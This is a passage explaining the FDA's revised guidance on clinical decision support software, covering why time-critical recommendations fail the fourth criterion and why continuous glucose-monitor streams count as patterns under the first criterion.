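For urgent decisions, no explanation will satisfy the fourth criterion, because the FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA intends not to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would be a device under FDA oversight. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

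Under the first criterion, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. A developer who feeds such a stream into a risk model to track a patient's condition over time would therefore lose the exemption, even if the model were additive and every doctor could read its curves.
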